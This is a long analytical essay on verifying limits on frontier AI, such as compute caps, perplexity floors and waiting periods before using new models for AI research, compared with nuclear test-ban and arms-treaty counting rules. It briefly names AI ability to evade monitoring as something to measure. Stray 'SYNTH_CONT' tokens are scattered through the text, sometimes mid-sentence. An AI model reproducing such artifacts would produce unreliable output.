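Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, propose a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limits would rise as developers demonstrated sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could still hold a company back.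 But according to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman name no outside body to verify compliance. Without one, each company would judge its own safeguards.

A perplexity limit would set a minimum loss for each model. It resembles neither a test ban nor an arsenal ceiling, because a company could use as many chips and FLOP as it liked as long as its models' loss stayed above the minimum. The nearest nuclear counterpart is probably the INF Treaty, which defined the missiles it banned by their range. But another state can estimate a missile's range from a test flight, whereas each laboratory measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can compare how fast two laboratories' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

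Measuring perplexity solves one problem with caps on training compute. If a developer finds a method that produces a better model from the same number of FLOP, the improvement doesn't count toward a compute cap, but it usually lowers perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who was unsure whether perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

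Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, lists several OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
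| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, respectively.

Kaplan also warned that developers could change the measured loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on loss alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Critics of missile ceilings make much the same objection.

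Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models with published weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways forward. Companies would then have more reason to invest in both, so the cap might slow progress by less than half.

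As an alternative, Kaplan suggests combining several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but the companies would also have to agree on how to weight each measure.

### Limits on pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes legislation that includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

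Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day waiting period as an experiment and has delayed a pre-training run by six weeks. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. His estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Those for the waiting periods assume that developers keep observing them as AI progress accelerates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
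|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. This figure is probably a slight underestimate. Lifland would prefer a longer waiting period and caps on the compute that companies devote to AI research, and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would probably require an international agreement.

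Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher and calls a 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, which is little time to solve a research problem that has been open for years.

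A waiting period sets a minimum time between training a model and using it for a particular purpose. It doesn't limit the size of a training run or the number of chips, and none of the nine nuclear treaties has a similar rule. The voluntary American moratorium on nuclear tests is similar in that one party adopted it without a treaty. But the moratorium stopped the tests, while Anthropic may keep training and only has to postpone one use of the model.

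*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) takes its precedent from banking, comparing the outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. The opening of Altman and Brockman's 2026 essay discusses human control, commercial competition and national security, but does not use arms control as a model.

In their 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an agency like the IAEA, as AI Business reported in *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. The IAEA's inspections mainly check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them, so the agency is not a precedent for a test ban or an arsenal ceiling. The three also wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even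 this might fail.

The table sets out what the main proposals take from their precedents.

| Proposal | What it limits | Precedent | What it borrows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap of Scher and colleagues | FLOP in each run | Threshold Test Ban; START I and the Washington treaty for going below current levels | A numerical limit on each event | The test ban's high threshold; the removal of what already exists |
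| Chip register of Scher and colleagues | Where clusters above 16 H100-equivalents may be | START I and the Washington treaty | Declarations, regular updates, inspections | A ceiling on the total |
| Greenblatt's chip destruction | Chips that each side keeps after a one-time cut | START and New START, suggested in replies | Verified destruction | Equal ceilings that stay in force |
| Capability limits of Altman and Brockman at OpenAI | How capable models may become | No nuclear treaty in the opening argument | Nothing from test bans or arsenal ceilings | Outside verification |
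| Speed limit of Amodei | How soon a new model may help to build the next | Bank supervision, for the evaluators | Inspectors who work inside the company | Any cap on FLOP or chips |

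## Setting a threshold and measuring the size of an event

The Threshold Test Ban, MIRI's precedent for its training cap, set the limit at 150 kilotons, which spared the parties arguments over vague wording. But the United States and the Soviet Union still disputed for much of the 1980s whether Soviet tests had exceeded that limit, because they had not settled how to measure a test's yield.

### Why 150 kilotons

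The limit had little to do with what seismologists could detect. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow in 1974. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because he had learned overnight that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the highest was chosen because it interfered least with American weapons programs. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could presumably still fire them on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

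The limit took effect almost two years after the two leaders signed the treaty. In the meantime, the United States tested devices with yields roughly two to seven times the threshold. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles. A cap on training compute with a known start date would similarly encourage developers to rush through runs above the cap before it took effect.

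The parties also had to define a single test. Under the protocol they eventually added to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), known as the Threshold Test Ban, all explosions within a tenth of a second and within a circle two kilometers across count as one test, and their yields are added together. Otherwise a state could have fired two 100-kiloton devices side by side and called them two legal tests. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the parties agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, an allowance officials called the "whoops" clause.

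### From ground motion to kilotons

A seismic station thousands of kilometers away records an explosion's P waves, the first waves to arrive, which travel through the earth much as sound travels through air. Analysts take the largest amplitude in the first few seconds, divide it by the wave's period, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude, m. One unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in amplitude. The analysts then find the yield Y, in kilotons, from

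m = a + b log Y

where a and b come from past explosions of known yield.

The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep below both sites is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, has no such layer. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site:

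Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

For 150 kilotons, log Y is 2.176, so the magnitudes are

Semipalatinsk: 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08

Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 × 2.176 = 5.68

The same explosion produces P waves about two and a half times as large at the Soviet site. An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude into the Nevada formula would get

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67

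Y = 467 kilotons

and would conclude that a legal test had broken the limit three times over. American seismologists knew of this effect before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also absorbs less, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

Two kinds of error affect such estimates. Scatter differs from one measurement to the next, so analysts can reduce it by combining several types of seismic wave. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combination is accurate to within

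K^(1/√n)

With K = 2, combining three methods reduces the factor to 1.5. Averaging does not remove a bias, such as the one from the rock, because the bias shifts every measurement of the same kind in the same direction. The direct remedy is to calibrate the site with an explosion whose yield both sides know.

### The accusations against the Soviet Union

Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, though neither had ratified the treaty, and the US Air Force office that monitors foreign tests soon reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the rock. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data supported, because it wanted to be fairly sure it didn't underestimate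 Soviet tests.

The formulas above give a full correction of 0.40 magnitude units at 150 kilotons. Applying only half of that correction still puts a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 265 kilotons. The US government kept its own coefficients classified, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect. From 1981 to 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

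The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* makes the accusers' case, arguing that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. The Alaskan explosion is evidence against the first claim, because it had revealed the bias 12 years earlier. The second claim is roughly what we would expect from half a correction. By the formulas above, a Soviet test that appeared to be 300 kilotons after the half correction was really about 172 kilotons. Scatter could explain the difference between that and the 150-kiloton limit, especially if critics picked the highest readings from a long series.

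Other evidence also suggested that the Soviet Union had complied. Surface-wave measurements gave nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, for its seven largest weapons tests between 1976 and 1982, as one would expect if designers used the full allowance without exceeding it. Evernden and Marsh (1987) concluded in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that neglecting the geology had led to incorrect claims of cheating. Even with the best estimate of the geological correction, a few Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, but van der Vink and Paine report that all of these were within the range expected from scatter.

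American officials also misdescribed the scatter in seismic estimates. The government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test has only about 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. A cheating state could not control the error, and a series of illegal tests would almost certainly have produced some readings far above the limit. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same uncertainty because they reasoned that monitors would notice sustained cheating and that an occasional undetected test would bring little military benefit.

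Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials opposed to any further test ban used the uncertainty to delay one. The two were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet site. But their statistics are sound, and a former Reagan official described the same strategy in 1988.

The treaty contained a remedy for the bias. Its original protocol required each side to disclose the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after both had ratified the treaty. Some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The exchange of data, which would have improved those measurements, therefore did not happen until June 1988.

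### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic stations with CORRTEX, a method that measures the shock wave at the test site. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, explains that the administration considered remote seismology too inaccurate to verify the limit. For CORRTEX, engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast it shortens over a few milliseconds. Analysts work out the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

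At yields near 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the method's result by about 50 kilotons. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in rock familiar to American testers. *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim* (Pound and Kent, 1990) found an uncertainty of roughly 26% above 40 kilotons, using data from forty explosions. That supports the claim, but the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate.

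In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out the methods together on one explosion at each other's test site. They set the yield at no less than 100 kilotons and as close as practical to the 150-kiloton limit, so that the results would apply there.

| | Kearsarge | Shagan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 17, 1988 | September 14, 1988 |
| Site | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
| Depth of the device | 616 meters | 642 meters |
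| Visitors' recording station | 580 meters from the hole | 1,000 meters from the hole |
| Yield, in kilotons | 155 to 163 by CORRTEX, 140 by Soviet seismology, according to press reports | About 112, from its seismic waves |

*Nuclear Test-Experimental Science*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report, describes the preparations. At each site the Americans placed six CORRTEX cables in the bomb's own hole and six in a second hole nearby. The Soviet team used a similar cable system called MIZ, along with switches that the shock wave closed as it passed. Both sides also measured the two explosions from distant seismic stations. The result from the bomb's own hole was to be the standard for judging the other methods. Before the tests, the two delegations exchanged data on past explosions, and the Americans gave the Soviet scientists a CORRTEX unit to take apart. The two sides never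 agreed on a preferred method, but each came to understand the other's methods.

The reported results for Kearsarge were awkward for the United States. CORRTEX, the method it had promoted, measured the American test at 163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate matched the planned yield of 140 kilotons. The State Department announced that the test had complied. It probably had, since that CORRTEX reading is compatible with a true yield as low as 125 kilotons. But the Soviet Union could have used the same argument about measurement scatter to defend its own tests.

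Two explosions could not settle a dispute over a decade of earlier tests, but newly published data and the winding down of the Cold War helped to end it. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk. A seismic station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the earth's crust from four of these explosions, and van der Vink and Paine show that all four measurements agree with the published yields to within 30%. In February 1990 the Bush administration's report to Congress no longer called violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested them.

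The two sides agreed on new protocols in June 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban and its companion treaty on peaceful explosions both entered into force on December 11, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). If a weapon test has a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* now lets the other side measure the shock wave at the site or record the explosion at designated seismic stations. If the planned yield is above 35 kilotons, the other side may inspect the site. If a country conducts fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side may still measure two of its largest tests that year to keep the calibration going. If a test has an unusual layout, the other side may demand a second test with a standard layout for comparison.

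American teams never used the protocol on a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had conducted its last one in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

### Two ways to count FLOP

Developers can calculate the size of a training run from the numbers of weights and tokens (the design method) or from the number of chips and how long they run (the hardware method). An inspector can count chips and days but has to rely on the developer for the numbers of weights and tokens.

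The hardware method is enough to check the figures behind MIRI's 16-chip rule. Scher and colleagues put the time that 16 H100s need at about 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and about two years for 10²⁴. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At half of that, the rate for 16 chips is

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

and 10²² FLOP take 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run a hundred times as large takes 730 days. The figures are correct, but they assume an efficient operator who uses 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers and the same share of peak, the times double to about two weeks and four years.

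Both methods can be used for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published the necessary details. The design method gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which achieved 38 to 43% of their 16-bit peak. The hardware method therefore gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 to 25% more than the design method. Some of the chip-hours may have gone to restarts or to post-training, which the design method leaves out. The agreement is about as good as CORRTEX achieved, but it depends on a cooperative developer. If an outsider knew only that the share of peak was between 20 and 50%, their highest estimate would be 2.5 times their lowest, before considering any other source of error.

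### What the parties would have to settle

Number precision is the closest counterpart to the rock under Semipalatinsk. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for 20 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The run uses 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's cap. An inspector who assumed 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast, would calculate 1.4 × 10²⁴ and report a violation. Like the Nevada formula, the wrong assumption produces the same error every time, so repeated observations would only make the inspector more confident in the wrong figure. The newest chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which are faster still. The parties would also have to decide whether a 4-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one, since it does less arithmetic.

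A related choice is whether to count the operations the design calls for or those the chips perform. Developers often have the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of these results raises the total by a third, from about six operations per weight per token to eight, without changing the finished model.

Large runs also crash or go wrong, and developers then return to an earlier saved copy. The discarded work does not improve the final weights, so a developer could reasonably leave it out of the total. But if failed work is exempt, developers have a reason to label useful experiments as failures. Counting everything the chips do would be simpler, though it would penalize developers for bad luck. A training cap needs no "whoops" clause for accidental breaches, because a developer can watch the total rise and stop the run before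 the limit.

Reinforcement learning breaks the usual design formula. The model writes many attempts at a task, at about two FLOP per weight for each token, and then trains on some of them at six. Take a model with 10¹¹ weights that writes 10¹² tokens and trains on a tenth of them:

writing: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

MIRI would prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. This run uses more than two and a half times that limit if generating text counts as well as training, but it is legal if only the training counts.

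Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, raises the same question on a larger scale. A model with 10¹² weights uses about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 10¹² tokens. Training a smaller model with 10¹⁰ weights on that text takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the compute used to write the text counts toward the smaller model's total, the parties also need a rule for text that several developers share, or that the first model wrote for paying customers.

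Developers could use fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, to split up a run. A developer could train up to the limit, stop, and later continue from the saved weights in what it calls a new run. The nuclear parties handled the equivalent problem by adding up explosions that were close together in space and time. That would not work for training, because a developer can wait a year or move the weights to another country. The natural rule is to count all the computation that went into a set of weights, including the computation behind any earlier model it started from. An inspector would then need to know the model's history as well as what the chips did.

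### Thresholds in European and California law

Two laws already use compute thresholds and resolve some of these questions. The European Union's AI Act uses one to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses one to identify frontier models.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
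| Kind of operation | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| What adds to the total | Pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Result of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer has to assess and reduce it, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The developer has to publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework |

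Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A frontier run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 130 times the European threshold and 13 times the Californian one. Neither law adjusts the count for number precision or mentions abandoned runs. The European text refers only to floating-point numbers, so a developer that trained with integers might argue that its operations do not count.

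The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates from either the design or the hardware, with an error of up to 30%. The Reagan administration claimed the same accuracy for CORRTEX. As a rule of thumb under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

These laws can tolerate loose accounting because neither threshold is a cap. A developer just above the line takes on paperwork and safety duties but may still train the model. Under a prohibition, developers would probably work close to the limit, as the Soviet designers did, and a 30% error could determine whether a developer was judged compliant or accused of a violation. An error of that size still would not hide a serious violation. A frontier run is 1,300 times MIRI's cap, so an inspector whose estimate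 was off by a factor of two would still recognize it.

### A joint calibration experiment for compute

The United States and China could run an experiment like the one in 1988. Each would train a model of agreed design on agreed data, in its own data center and on its own chips, while engineers from the other side watched. The engineers could calculate the number of operations almost exactly from the design, so that number would serve as the standard, as measurements from the cables in the bomb's own hole did in 1988. The visitors would also record what an inspector could observe later, such as the number of chips, the hours and the electricity. Comparing these records with the calculated number would show how many operations each type of chip performs per hour and per kilowatt-hour.

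This experiment would be far easier to repeat than a nuclear explosion. A thousand H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform 3.4 × 10²² FLOP in a day, so the two sides could collect dozens of results in a few months, with different precisions and cluster sizes. They would need some large clusters, because chips often achieve a smaller share of their peak when more of them work together. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and this experiment could be a modest first step.

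Shared data on chip performance could largely settle disputes about converting chip time into operations, such as how many operations a cluster of Huawei chips performs in a month of ordinary training. Without such data, American analysts would have to judge Chinese chips by their experience with Nvidia's, much as they once estimated the size of Soviet tests from how rock in Nevada carried seismic waves.

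But the results would not last as long as a seismic calibration, because developers replace their chips every few years and keep improving their software, while nobody can change the rock under a test site. A developer could also run its chips inefficiently during the experiment to make inspectors underestimate its later runs. The two sides would have to repeat the measurements regularly, with little warning, and compare them with other users' results on the same chips.

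Negotiators would have to decide whether failed runs or synthetic data should count, because an experiment could not answer that. An experiment also could not detect undeclared runs or stop developers from getting more capability out of each FLOP every year. It would do little to restrain a government that wanted a dispute, since some uncertainty would always remain.

The Soviet case also suggests holding the experiment before a treaty is ratified. The 1974 protocol made the exchange of calibration data wait for ratification. If the two countries did the same, doubts about measurement could again delay the data needed to resolve them. They could start even before agreeing on a cap, since neither would have to give up chips or stop training to take part.

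## Counting what is held

A missile's nose cone covers its warheads, so nobody outside the missile base can see how many it carries. A ceiling on an arsenal therefore needs a counting rule, which turns something the other side can check into a number that counts against the ceiling. For an American missile submarine, for example, the rule could count the submarine as one, its 20 launch tubes, or the warheads inside, which could number from 20 to 160. The treaty doesn't limit whatever the rule leaves out, so planners have a reason to build more of it.

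### SALT I counted launchers

SALT I froze launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring or hide launchers from it. Neither side could start building new silos after July 1, 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950. But both could put better missiles into their launchers, and the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that this left them free to add MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

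The negotiators knew about this gap. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's official history, the Soviet Union got higher launcher ceilings to make up for the American lead in warheads and accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* records that the United States had kept 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles since 1967. The Naval Submarine League dates the jump in warheads to the arrival of two new missiles, the Minuteman III in 1970, with three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971, with up to ten. The yearly figures come from Historical Statistics of the United States.

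| Year | Warheads for land-based missiles | Warheads for submarine missiles | Total | Missile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,096 | 1,630 | 2,726 | 1,710 |
| 1972 | 1,726 | 3,276 | 5,002 | 1,710 |
| 1977 | 2,251 | 5,477 | 7,728 | 1,710 |

Some submarine missiles already carried three warheads in 1969, but could deliver them only to a single target. During the five years of the freeze, the United States added more than 2,700 missile warheads without adding a launcher. The freeze did nothing to stop this increase, though it did not cause it, since the American program had begun two years before the freeze.

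The Soviet Union followed a few years later. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that Soviet strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose from 2,550 in 1972 to 7,488 in 1980. The Pentagon's public estimates were lower, at 6,000 for the start of 1980. Norris and Cochran did not know how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, so they assumed the most it could carry or used the number from a later treaty's counting rule. Their totals are probably somewhat too high as a result.

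American officials also disagreed about what to count in the next treaty. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to limit throw-weight, the weight of the payload a missile can carry, because Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more or heavier warheads. Henry Kissinger and his staff preferred to count launchers and warheads, partly because they thought the Soviets would accept such limits more easily.

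### SALT II counted by type

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, closed part of the gap with a separate ceiling of 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be on land. Satellites could not tell which missiles had MIRVs, but radars and other sensors could follow flight tests. The treaty therefore counted every launcher for a type of missile as a MIRV launcher if a party had ever tested that type with two or more independently aimed warheads, except for launchers used for tests and training.

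A single event could thus determine the count for a large part of an inventory. Suppose a state has 300 missiles of one type, each with a single warhead, and test-flies one of them with two. All 300 launchers now count against the MIRV ceiling, even if the state never changes the other 299 missiles. The rule overcounts, but nobody has to look inside a nose cone to apply it.

SALT II applied similar reasoning to silos and aircraft. It counted every silo in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a MIRV silo because the MIRV silos there looked like the others. It also counted every aircraft of a bomber type unless visible differences showed that the aircraft could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to make such visible changes to 31 bombers that it used as tankers.

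The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type. This rule was weak where a side had tested more warheads on a missile than it deployed. The United States had flown the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three. At seven each, its 550 missiles of this type could have carried 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650, so the United States separately promised to stay at three. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that SALT II limited Soviet MIRVs only moderately.

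### The INF Treaty counted to zero

The INF Treaty needed no rule for counting warheads because it banned whole types of missile. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. After that, any missile of a banned type, anywhere, was a violation, whatever it carried.

The parties still had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a similar first stage, so American monitors lived beside the plant and checked large containers leaving through its gate. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Checking containers at the gate avoids having to search a whole country for new missiles, but it works only for factories the other side knows about.

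### START I and New START counted warheads

START I was the first of these treaties to put a ceiling on warheads, but it did not count them directly. Each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by a number for each type:

counted warheads = sum over all types of (launchers × warheads attributed to the type)

The US State Department's *START Treaty* shows how the attributed warhead numbers were set. The parties agreed on a number for each existing missile type and recorded it in a shared database. A new type counted as carrying the highest number of warheads it had been flight-tested with. START I also capped total throw-weight, the quantity Schlesinger had wanted to limit, at 3,600 metric tons.

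Bombers counted as far fewer warheads than they could carry. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber with such cruise missiles counted as ten and could carry 20. The undercounting was deliberate, because American officials considered bombers less dangerous in a crisis than missiles. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and their crews can turn back.

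New START replaced the attributed warhead numbers for missiles with actual counts. Each side declared how many warheads its deployed missiles carried, and inspectors checked a few missiles chosen at random. The parties still counted each bomber as one warhead, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day and an inspector would have found none.

The difference between the rules is easiest to see with a small force. Suppose a state has ten missiles and ten bombers. It has tested the missile with eight warheads but deploys it with four, and each bomber can carry 16 bombs. The force can deliver

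10 × 4 + 10 × 16 = 200 warheads.

| Treaty | Count for this force |
|---|---|
| SALT I | 10 launchers |
| SALT II | 20 delivery vehicles, including 10 with MIRVs |
| START I | 10 × 8 + 10 × 1 = 90 warheads |
| New START | 10 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 50 warheads |

The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called New START's bomber rule "fake" and warned that a state could use the room it freed to put more warheads on fast missiles, but the error was modest for the United States. The Federation's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* breaks down the first American declaration of 1,800 warheads into about 1,650 on missiles and about 150 for bombers. It estimates that the bomber bases held 300 weapons or fewer, which would make the true total at most about 1,950. Fewer than half of the bombers counted had a nuclear mission.

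A more serious limitation is that a count of current warheads is a poor guide to how many a state could soon have. The American plan under New START put 1,090 warheads on 240 Trident missiles. Each missile could carry eight, or 1,920 in all, so the United States could add 830 warheads from storage without building a missile. Under START I, the unused places would have counted as warheads unless the United States used a formal procedure to lower the number attributed to each missile.

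### The dispute over converted launchers

Every ceiling also needs a rule for when an object stops counting. Under START I, a silo counted until its owner had blown it up or dug it out to a depth of several meters. The United States left 100 silos empty between 2005 and 2008 without destroying them, and each still counted as if it held a fully loaded missile. Under New START, which was cheaper to follow, an owner could fill a silo with gravel, or convert a launcher or bomber so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons.

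Conversion led to the treaty's longest-running argument over counting. The United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, reportedly by removing the devices that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use. In February 2018, the Russian news agency TASS reported the Foreign Ministry's complaint that Russia could not confirm that the 56 tubes and 41 bombers were unable to carry nuclear weapons. Russia also objected that the United States had left four silos out of its count by calling them training silos. The New Daily (2021) reports that Russia repeated these objections three months after the two countries extended the treaty.

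The numbers mattered because the United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most it could have. With the disputed ones, the total would have been

800 + 56 + 41 + 4 = 901.

The United States argued that the treaty did not require irreversible changes and that Russia could use inspections to confirm that the tubes remained disabled. The Congressional Research Service notes that a party had to demonstrate its method if the other side had doubts, but the other side could not demand a different method. The American reading of the treaty was therefore probably sound. Russia's complaint was still reasonable, because a navy that can disable a tube by removing parts can presumably put them back.

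### Why a cap should not count chips

A cap on the number of AI chips would repeat the mistake of SALT I. Suppose a treaty allows each side 100,000 chips. Nvidia's published specifications give these peak speeds for arithmetic with 16-bit numbers:

| Chip | Year | Operations a second, each | Operations a second, 100,000 chips | Time for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at a third of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
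| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 4 years |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 15 months |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

A state that replaced all its A100s with B200s would have the same number of chips but seven times as much computing power. Similarly, the number of American missile warheads grew 2.8-fold between 1969 and 1977 while the number of launchers stayed constant.

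The problem is worse for chips than for MIRVs, which divided a missile's payload into more and smaller pieces. Norris and Cochran list three 170-kiloton warheads for the early Minuteman III, a total of 510 kilotons, while the missile it replaced had carried a single warhead of more than a megaton. The newer missile could hit more targets, but its total explosive power was lower. A newer chip does more arithmetic in total, so replacing old chips with new ones increases computing power even if the number of chips stays the same.

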